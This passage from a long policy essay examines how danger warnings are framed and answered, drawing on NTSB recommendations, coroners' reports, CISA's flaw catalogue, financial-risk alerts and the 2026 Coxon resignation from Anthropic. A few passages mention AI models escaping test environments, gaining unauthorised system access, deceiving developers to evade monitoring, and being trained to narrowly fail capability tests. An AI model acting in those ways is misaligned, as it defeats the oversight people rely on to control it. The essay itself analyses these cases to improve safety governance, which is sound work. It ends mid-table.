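Restricting one capability is the easiest of the three to begin, because a single developer can do it by vetting its own account holders. But if criminals can download another company's model with the same ability, vetting will inconvenience honest users and protect hardly anyone. It also does nothing about the model's other dangerous abilities. A warning can therefore ask for a clear action that is too small for the danger it describes. Someone who believes that AI may soon escape human control should not ask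 only for better account checks just because a company is likely to agree to them.

An if-then prompt could make either of the last two proposals easier to follow. A developer might tell its staff, "When a customer asks for access to the flaw-finding tool, check their employer before you open the account." Nobody has shown that such prompts work as well in organisations as they did with individual clinicians, who could change their own prescriptions without asking anyone.

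### When the sender does not know the remedy

Requiring a complete proposal from everyone who notices a danger would be unreasonable, and it would suppress some of the most valuable warnings. A passer-by who smells gas does not need to know how to repair the pipe. Similarly, the person best placed to see a problem is often a junior employee or an outside researcher, who may not know what the company could do about it.

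The passer-by can still propose an action by telling the residents to leave and ring the gas company. Someone who doesn't know the remedy has a reason to ask for an investigation, and that request can have the same six parts as any other.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, made such a request in July 1985. The company made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle, and Boisjoly had seen hot gas get past their rubber seals. He wrote to a vice-president that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew unless it assigned a team to the problem. Boisjoly told a specific person what the danger was and what action to take, even though he didn't yet know how to fix the seals.

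The company did set up a team, but its members complained within months that they could not get the support they needed. Meanwhile, NASA flew five more missions. The night before the next launch, in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers argued for a delay because cold weather would stiffen the seals, but their managers overruled them. A seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The request for a team was reasonable, but it left open whether the shuttle should keep flying while the team worked.

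Asking for an investigation is an adequate action when the answer could change what the recipient does and will arrive while there is still time to act. The sender should also say what to do in the meantime if waiting is dangerous. Suppose that an outside researcher sees a model break into a copy of the hospital records system once, and cannot explain how it did so. She could write to the developer, the invented company Arden:

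> To the head of security testing at Arden: your unreleased model got past a test copy of the Tallow login page yesterday. I don't know how. Please repeat the test 300 times, starting from the attached log, and keep the model's hacking tools switched off until you have the results. If it gets in again, delay the release until you can block the method. The test should take one engineer about three days.

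A test with too few attempts will not settle the question. If the model failed all 300 attempts, the developer could be about 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions was below 1%. If it failed 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

By contrast, a head of security testing who reads "more research is needed" does not learn what to find out or what to do with the answer.

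Someone without the time or knowledge to write even this much can still report what they saw to a person whose job is to work out the response. That person then has to add the recommended action before passing the warning to whoever will decide.

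## Deadlines, triggers and the duty to reply

A recipient can understand a warning, agree with it and still do nothing for months, because nothing requires a decision by a particular date. Institutions that regularly issue warnings have two main ways to prevent this. A duty to reply requires the recipient to say, by a set date, what it will do or why it will not act. A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that sets off an agreed action.

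### Recommendations after transport accidents

On 4 September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control mechanism to unscrew in flight. The NTSB cannot order safety changes, so it sent recommendations to the regulators and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company's manual now requires a new ring whenever mechanics repair the part or take it apart.

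The NTSB closed three of these recommendations in April 2026, more than three years after the crash. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page says that closing one usually takes several years. The procedure has four steps:

1. The NTSB writes to the organisation best able to act, describing a specific problem and how to correct it. It marks the recommendation "Open—Await Response".
2. If the letter goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code allows 90 days for a written reply. The Secretary must agree to adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse, with a timetable for anything adopted and reasons for anything refused.
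3. The NTSB publishes the reply and grades it. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means that the NTSB wants the recipient to reconsider, or to move faster.
4. The NTSB keeps checking until it closes the recommendation. As the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the labels, "Closed—Acceptable Action" requires completed action, so a promise is not enough. "Closed—Reconsidered" can mean that the recipient persuaded the NTSB that its proposal would not work.

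In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) tightened its procedure for responding to the NTSB. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet with the NTSB at least quarterly, and report serious disagreements to the department's leadership.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The rate was already 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008. It reflects the NTSB's own judgement of whether recipients did what it asked or something equivalent, and does not measure how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

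The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* also reports 197 recommendations, all addressed to the Coast Guard or parts of the Department of Transportation, that were still open at the end of the year with a response the NTSB considered unacceptable. They included 62 to the road safety regulator and 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). During the year the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

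One of the 12 failures concerned the term "aerial work". The NTSB wanted the FAA to define it in regulations so that operators could not stretch an exemption from the usual rules. The FAA replied that its existing guidance was enough and it would take no further action. The NTSB disagreed, but it could only close the recommendation as unacceptable and publish both sides' reasons.

### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

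Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to a person or organisation that may have the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, as the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes no action. The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply.

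The NTSB recommends specific actions, while coroners describe their concerns and leave the recipient to choose a remedy. Leaving that choice open suits a coroner who knows how one patient died but not how to run a hospital. It also makes the reply harder to assess, because there is no specific request to compare it with.

Estimates of how many recipients fail to reply vary widely. The law firm TLT cites the PFD Tracker, a database of the reports, which classed 25.2% of responses as overdue on 1 July 2025. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) gives the Chief Coroner's figure of 16 reports from 2024 with at least one reply outstanding. Coroners issued 713 reports that year, so this is about 2%. The two figures cover different periods, and the Chief Coroner counts a reply as missing only after the coroner's office has confirmed it. A database that relied on published replies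 would also count as overdue any that arrived but were not published.

Coroners cannot punish a recipient who ignores them. They also have no power to check whether an organisation has changed its procedures as it claims. The Chief Coroner defends this limit by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators". The main pressure on recipients comes from publicity. Every six months the Chief Coroner publishes a list of those who have not replied. *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) covers replies due up to 14 June 2026.

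### Warnings and recommendations about the financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. The EU created it after the 2008 financial crisis, and its members include the heads of the national central banks. Its founding regulation lets it issue warnings and recommendations, which have different legal effects.

In a warning, the ESRB tells a country or an authority that a significant risk exists, but the recipient has no duty to respond. In a recommendation, the ESRB also proposes remedial action and sets a timetable, and the addressees must "act or explain", which means reporting what they have done and justifying any inaction. If the ESRB finds the explanation inadequate, it tells the Council, where ministers from the member states meet. It can also publish the recommendation after giving the addressees a chance to comment.

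In November 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets, such as high household debt. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) because it judged that they had not done enough about the risks. It sent Austria one in a later round. The eighth country, the United Kingdom, had left the EU by then.

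So every warned country that stayed in the EU later received the stronger document. The ESRB evidently thought that describing the risk had not been enough. This does not prove that the warnings failed, because several governments tightened their lending rules in the meantime, and house prices kept rising for reasons that a financial regulator cannot control.

### Repair dates for software flaws

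The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already using. It began the catalogue in November 2021 because organisations face tens of thousands of new flaws a year and cannot repair them all at once. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, says that attackers have used fewer than 4% of known flaws.

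CISA adds a flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities only if the flaw has an official identification number, there is evidence that attackers have tried to exploit it, and a remedy is available. Each entry states the required action and a date, which is binding for federal civilian agencies and advisory for everyone else. Because a remedy must be available, every entry gives the reader something to do. But the warning usually goes out after somebody has been attacked, since CISA requires evidence of attempted exploitation.

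*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compared how quickly organisations repaired flaws, using the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. The median repair time was 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. However, nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the rest, so organisations had another reason to fix them quickly. Organisations repaired critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when they were in the catalogue, but there was almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

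The catalogue itself may not explain the remaining gap, because organisations can also learn from the news that attackers are using a flaw. Comparing federal agencies with other organisations that read the same entries is more informative. The agencies repaired 63% more flaws by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

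Federal agencies and other organisations could see the same flaw, remedy and date, but only the agencies had orders to comply. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the original directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline. The comparison suggests that a duty can speed up action even without a penalty. It is not conclusive, because the two groups also differ in other ways, and Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue.

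Setting a deadline does not give organisations more staff to meet it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

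In June 2026 CISA (2026) revised the rules to let agencies defer less urgent repairs. The deadline now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. It is three days for the most dangerous combinations and 14 or 60 days for others. CISA noted that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a repair and the first attack. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

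The table compares the four procedures.

| Procedure | What the addressee must do | Deadline | If the addressee does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation | Adopt all or part of it, or refuse with reasons | 90 days to reply, 30 if urgent | The NTSB publicly marks it unacceptable |
| Coroner's report | Describe its action, or explain why it proposes none | 56 days to reply | The Chief Coroner lists the missing reply |
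| ESRB recommendation | Act or explain | Set in each recommendation | The ESRB informs EU ministers |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws (federal agencies) | Apply the stated remedy | Set for each flaw | No penalty under the 2021 directive |

### Money released by a forecast

Under all four procedures, someone still has to make a decision after the warning arrives. Aid agencies have tried to make the main decision earlier. In anticipatory action, an agency agrees on the forecast level that will trigger action, what it will do then, and who will pay. It sets the money aside before the season begins. When the forecast reaches that level, the agency releases the money without a new appeal to donors.

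The United Nations used this method in Bangladesh in July 2020. A ten-day flood forecast triggered preparations by agencies, and a five-day forecast then triggered the release of the money. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of 23,434 households along the Jamuna river, mostly through mobile phones, before the flood peaked.

In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) surveyed households about three months after the flood and compared recipients of the payments with similar households that had not received them. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. At the time of the survey, they were also eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less high-cost debt.

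The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The main comparison was also between recipients and people who got no money, so it supports sending cash before a flood but does not show how much of the benefit came from sending it early instead of a few weeks later.

### What triggers cost

A trigger is a commitment, made before anyone is under pressure, to act when a threshold is reached. People will therefore also act on false alarms that reach the threshold. That is tolerable when the action is a payment to poor families, who can use the money even if no flood comes, but it would be harder to defend if the action were evacuating a city.

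A trigger can also remain unmet during the kind of disaster it was designed for. In 2017 the World Bank launched insurance that would pay poor countries during a pandemic. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance did not pay because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A separate cash fund did help. The second-country rule limited the insurance to international outbreaks, but it also meant that containing Ebola within one country would prevent a payment.

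People may also dispute the measurement. Malawi had insured itself against drought with African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, and declared a disaster in April 2016. Using a computer model, the insurer estimated that the drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payment, while the government estimated about 6.5 million. The model was based on a slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The insurer corrected the model and agreed in November to pay about $8 million, seven months after the declaration.

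Malawi's experience suggests that a trigger needs a procedure for correcting mistakes. But if officials can override the trigger whenever they dislike the result, they will have the argument it was meant to avoid. One compromise is to let a named group activate the plan when the measure has clearly missed a disaster, but not let the group block an activation because its members doubt the forecast.

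### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists may send a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", to the European Commission's AI Office. The panel may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many kinds of task, poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

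The alert must give reasons and include at least three things:

- a point of contact at the company that provides the model
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant

The Commission may then investigate, after informing the board of national representatives that advises it on the Act. It can ask the company for documents, evaluate the model itself, and tell the company to reduce a serious risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

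An alert therefore reaches a body with the authority to act, unlike most open letters about AI. But Article 90 does not require the panel to propose an action, estimate a probability or say how soon the harm could come. The panel can add these under "other information", and the experiments on incomplete warnings are a good reason to do so. Article 90 also does not require the Commission to reply by a set date.

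The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far, but Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, so the absence of a public alert is only weak evidence that none was issued. The coroners' system handles this better because it presumes that both the report and the reply will be public unless there is a compelling reason to restrict them. An alert about a dangerous ability might well contain details that should stay secret, but the Commission could still publish the dates when it received the alert and made a decision.

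### Incident reports in California and New York

Two US states have set deadlines for AI developers to report safety incidents after they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that fines will reach $1 million for a first violation.

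A critical safety incident under the Californian law could be a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. It could also be a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Without the law, governments might never hear of such events.

A report to an authority does not by itself warn the people at risk. Suppose the invented developer Arden tells California that criminals have stolen the model that can get past the Tallow login page. An official now knows about the theft, but hospitals that use Tallow and other developers with the same security weakness do not. Someone at the Office of Emergency Services has to work out who is in danger, decide what they should do and write to them. The law allows the office to share reports with other parts of government, but it exempts the reports from public records requests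 and does not require the office to warn possible victims.

CISA's catalogue includes that extra step, in which the agency turns evidence of an attack into an entry with a remedy and a date. An equivalent for AI would need staff who could assess an incident within hours. Of the software flaws that attackers had used, CISA found that half were first used within two days of disclosure. If attackers used a stolen model as quickly, a report on day 15 would come too late for many victims, and even the 72-hour limit would leave little warning.

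### Policies that start at a capability milestone

Some researchers want AI law to include its own triggers. In May 2024, *Science* published a proposal by 25 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would be strict if AI advanced rapidly and would relax if progress slowed, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Several developers have adopted a voluntary version by setting their own capability thresholds.

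The main attraction of such a policy is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on it. A legislator who thinks AI will never be able to design a biological weapon gives up little by supporting strict rules for a model that can, and someone who expects that ability next year gets the rules in time. A fixed date, such as the end-of-2026 deadline in a 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI, is unmistakable, but it doesn't adjust to how fast the technology is moving.

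A usable milestone has to specify the test, who runs it, the score that counts and what happens next. An invented rule might read:

> If the national AI institute finds that a model can break into at least 5 of the 20 test systems without human help, its developer must limit access to vetted users within seven days. The limit stays until the institute confirms that new safeguards stop the attacks.

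The drawbacks of triggers would all apply here. A model might pass the test but fail against real hospitals, so the trigger would activate falsely. The test would miss a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at tricking people into giving away their passwords. Developers would have a reason to dispute the score, or to train a model so that it narrowly fails. The institute could reduce the last problem by keeping the test systems secret and replacing them regularly.

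Unlike a flood forecast, which arrives before the flood, a capability test examines a model that already exists and that someone could steal. The trigger should therefore be set at a weaker ability than the one people fear, leaving enough time to put the safeguards in place before models reach the feared ability. The right margin depends on how quickly models are improving, so the institute would have to keep revising it.

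### Whether a duty to reply produces only letters

Critics of these procedures argue that organisations learn to write a satisfactory reply and then carry on as before. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* warns that the gap between identifying risks and acting on them may grow without stronger oversight, even as coroners issue more reports than ever.

The aftermath of a collision over Washington, DC, gives the critics a good example of how an agency can meet a deadline for answering and still postpone the decision. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace design that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report in early 2026 made 50 more. Six months later, the NTSB said the country was no closer to fixing many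 of the serious safety gaps. The aviation news service The Air Current reported that when the FAA responded on whether the airport was accepting too many arrivals an hour, it said any change would have to wait for an analysis in 2027.

Longer records also give the critics some support. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of NTSB recommendations to the FAA. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation and rated the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after a later crash.

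In 2025, the NTSB closed 33 recommendations to parts of the Department of Transportation, which has the 90-day duty to reply, and rated 27 of them (82%) acceptable. It closed 92 recommendations to all other recipients, such as companies and states, which don't have the duty, and rated 86 (93%) acceptable. This rough comparison gives no evidence that a duty to reply increases compliance, but it isn't good evidence against the duty either, because regulators often have to write a rule for a whole industry, while a manufacturer may only have to change its own manual.

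The objection is strongest against the coroners' system, where the coroner's involvement ends once the reply arrives and nobody is responsible for checking it. The NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it sees completed action, so a written reply alone cannot earn the best grade. The seaplane's manufacturer, for example, had to change its manual. The results for software flaws are also hard to dismiss as paperwork, because Bitsight scanned the machines themselves rather than relying on their owners' reports.

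Even a refusal can be useful to someone other than the sender. The Secretary of Transportation must report to Congress each year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished carrying out, and must explain any missed deadline in its timetable. A member of Congress who reads that the department lacks money or legal authority can try to provide it.

People who warn AI developers usually have no law to require an answer, but they can still ask for one and say what they will do with it. The outside researcher who wrote to Arden about its unreleased model could add:

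> Please tell me by 1 March whether you have run the 300 tests, what you found and what you will change. If you decide not to run them, please say why. On 2 March I will publish your answer, or say that you did not send one, without describing how the model got in. On 1 June I will ask for evidence of any change you have promised.

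## Who gives the warning and whether it is believed

Arden's head of security testing might not run the 300 tests without a reason to believe the researcher who asked for them. A phone alert arrives through an official channel, so recipients can mostly trust the source. Warnings about AI come from academics, campaigners, departing employees and the companies that build the models, so a decision-maker has to judge how much weight each one deserves.

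### What makes a source credible

A warning is evidence of danger only if the source would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. In symbols:

**odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)**

Suppose the regulator in the release example initially puts the probability of harm at 0.5% and will act if it reaches 2%. The table shows the effect of a warning from each of three invented sources.

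| Source | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains attention by warning | 80% | 60% | 0.7% |
| An independent tester with a good record | 80% | 10% | 3.9% |
| An employee who must resign to speak | 20% | 2% | 4.8% |

The company's warning barely changes the estimate, because the company would probably have given it anyway. An employee's resignation is strong evidence of danger because, although few employees would resign over a real danger, hardly any would resign without one. This conclusion depends heavily on the 2% figure, though. An employee who makes a sacrifice is unlikely to be lying but may still be mistaken.

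Agreement among sources helps most when they reached their views separately. If a second independent tester with the same record also gives a warning, the probability rises from 3.9% to 24%. If the second tester only repeats the first one's findings, it stays at 3.9%.

Psychologists have found that people respond to expertise and independence. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but varied the supposed source. They attributed one on atomic submarines to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when the source was credible, compared with 7% when it was not. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was more persuasive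 when arguing for stronger law enforcement than when arguing for weaker enforcement, which would have benefited him.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people are more persuasive when they have spent their own money on what they recommend. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign to promote solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 63% more households than those who had not. The organisers decided for themselves whether to buy panels, and keener ones may have been better recruiters, but follow-up experiments had similar results.

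### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Most forecasters worry about how their past accuracy affects their credibility. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. After controlling for other differences between tornadoes, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They also estimated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as lead time did.

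Their data recorded casualties but not what people did when they heard the warning. Later surveys measured this, with conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. They also found that people's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

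Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricane evacuation orders in one summer, and found that the false alarm from the first order had little influence on whether they left after the second. Mileti and Sorensen had already argued that false alarms need not reduce later responses if officials explain why the danger did not arrive.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) may partly reconcile these findings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, after receiving advice that had different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow it.

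False alarms probably do some harm, especially when they are frequent, but one or two won't necessarily ruin a source's credibility. The evidence is hard to apply to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can then see whether it was right. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe "soon" never clearly expires, so sceptics can count it as false while its sender still considers it open. People may also treat everyone who warns about AI as one source, and hold one person's failed prediction against the others.

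### GPT-2, a warning held against its source

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company released only a small version at first, and explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

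Many journalists reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". Some researchers objected that OpenAI was seeking publicity and making the work hard to check. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released their own copy, using an estimated $50,000 of computing.

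No disaster followed, and critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as a reason to discount developers' warnings. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI had described possible misuse without predicting a catastrophe, and a nine-month delay had few drawbacks, so even a small risk could have justified it. Machine-written spam also became common once better models were available. But OpenAI's warning was about one particular model, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

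OpenAI could have set a trigger in February by saying which findings would lead it to release the next version and which would make it stop. The November release would then have been the planned result of a test, and harder to portray as an embarrassing retreat.

### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

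Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from current models low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

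Coxon had claimed both that people inside the companies privately feared extinction and that the danger was real. Hubinger was well placed to confirm the first claim. His agreement is weaker evidence for the second, because the two men worked at the same company and may have heard the same arguments.

Coxon also gave up equity to speak. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which might lose value if governments slowed the industry. On the other hand, his expertise was in training models rather than making them safe. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared that competition would force it to cut corners later.

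The posts were much less specific about what anyone should do. *I Agree With Jacob*, a pseudonymous blog post (paddo, 2026), quotes Coxon's suggestion that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Straits Times reported that Coxon believed no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. A ban would be a protective action, but the suggestion did not specify who should impose it, which models it should cover or what would end it, so even a senator who believed the warning would have had to work out those details.

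### What senators, companies and the UN did

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several responses followed within days, but some events that news reports linked to the resignation were already under way.

| Date | Event | Could the posts have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Two House members, one from each party, publish a draft AI law | No |
| Late July | More than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ask Washington to support a coordinated slowdown | No |
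| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks | No |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | – |
| 10 September | News that a bipartisan Senate bill may appear the next week | They may have sped it up |
| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes an essay on pacing AI, then says he mostly agrees with Coxon | The remark, yes; the essay, perhaps |
| 14 September | The UN calls for "urgent action" on AI | Possibly |
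| 16 September | Campaign groups write to Senate leaders | In part |
| 29 September | Senators say talks on the bill are at a standstill | No sign of it |

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but his essay said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei wanted Anthropic to set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch, whereas Coxon did not think a private company should make that decision.

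The UN's response is harder to connect to the resignation. AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) mentions the furore over it, but that does not show the resignation prompted the call. The UN also has no power to make an American company pause.

The Senate bill has attracted the boldest claims. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators behind the same legislation. It calls Republican Ted Cruz a co-sponsor with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. But the senators had not released a bill. Three days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the bill's details were still unpublished and that it built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

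The senators' own statements are the closest thing to a primary source. Klobuchar said she was working towards a bipartisan agreement that would include requiring developers to work with government experts to test their models. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing the AI race. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) attributes the details to an unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist, who said the draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. Negotiators were also discussing whether the government could block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in court.

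Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By the next day, they disagreed over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). President Trump opposed new rules and called the issue a "hoax". On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

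The senators do not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced models, none of which is law.

### What the resignation caused

We can say the posts caused something only if we have some reason to think it would not have happened without them. Hubinger's reply and Amodei's remark to CNN easily meet this standard, since both men were responding to Coxon by name. Their statements also made it public that senior people at Anthropic shared the fear, which gives later warnings some support.

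The bill does not meet it. Its predecessor dated from the previous Congress, and three senators could hardly have negotiated a new bill in the day and a half between the posts and the first news of its momentum. The posts may have made the senators more eager to finish. According to paddo, Cruz called them "scary as hell". But the talks stalled within three weeks, and we cannot know whether they would have gone differently without the resignation.

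Another likely cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes the stir this caused. Lawmakers had new evidence of danger before Coxon resigned, and the same incidents may explain why so many people read his posts.

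The campaign groups' letter, published by ARI (2026), cites both the incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Unlike Coxon, the groups asked particular people to take specific actions. They asked senators for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stronger laws. A resignation may have its main effect by drawing attention that others can use to press a specific request. The Senate has so far not granted the groups' request.

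### The charge that developers' warnings are marketing

AI developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. They also profit if investors and customers think those models are powerful, and a warning that a model could end civilisation makes it sound powerful.

Critics made this charge in May 2023, when executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker argued that it distracted regulators from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, although he thought most of them meant well. Another version of the charge is that large companies want regulation because smaller rivals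 could not afford to comply with it.

The usual reply is that people seldom invent statements that damage them. US courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but the Federal Rules of Evidence allow some that were so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them true.

Whether this reply works depends on the statement. "Our next model could be dangerous" might attract investors, but "We do not have a plan to control it" is a much worse advertisement, particularly from a senior employee of a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Even then, the company may have a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue if it hides a serious risk. AI-related shares fell around the world when industry leaders called for a slower pace in mid-September, which is evidence against the view that such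 warnings always raise a company's value.

Coxon's resignation also counts against the marketing theory, since he gave up his Anthropic shares and attacked the company. But one employee's sincerity does not prove that the company's announcements are sincere. Executives may believe in the danger and also enjoy the publicity, so it is more useful to ask whether they act the way people who believed the warning would.

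### Conduct that would separate the two

The best evidence that a company believes its own warning is conduct that would be pointless or against its interests if it didn't. But a company can imitate each kind of conduct without giving up much.

| What the company does | Why a company seeking only publicity would avoid it | The cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delays a finished model or switches off a profitable ability | It loses revenue to rivals | Announcing a "delay" to a model that was not ready |
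| Reports its failures with evidence that others can check | Customers may lose confidence | Reporting only failures that make the model look clever |
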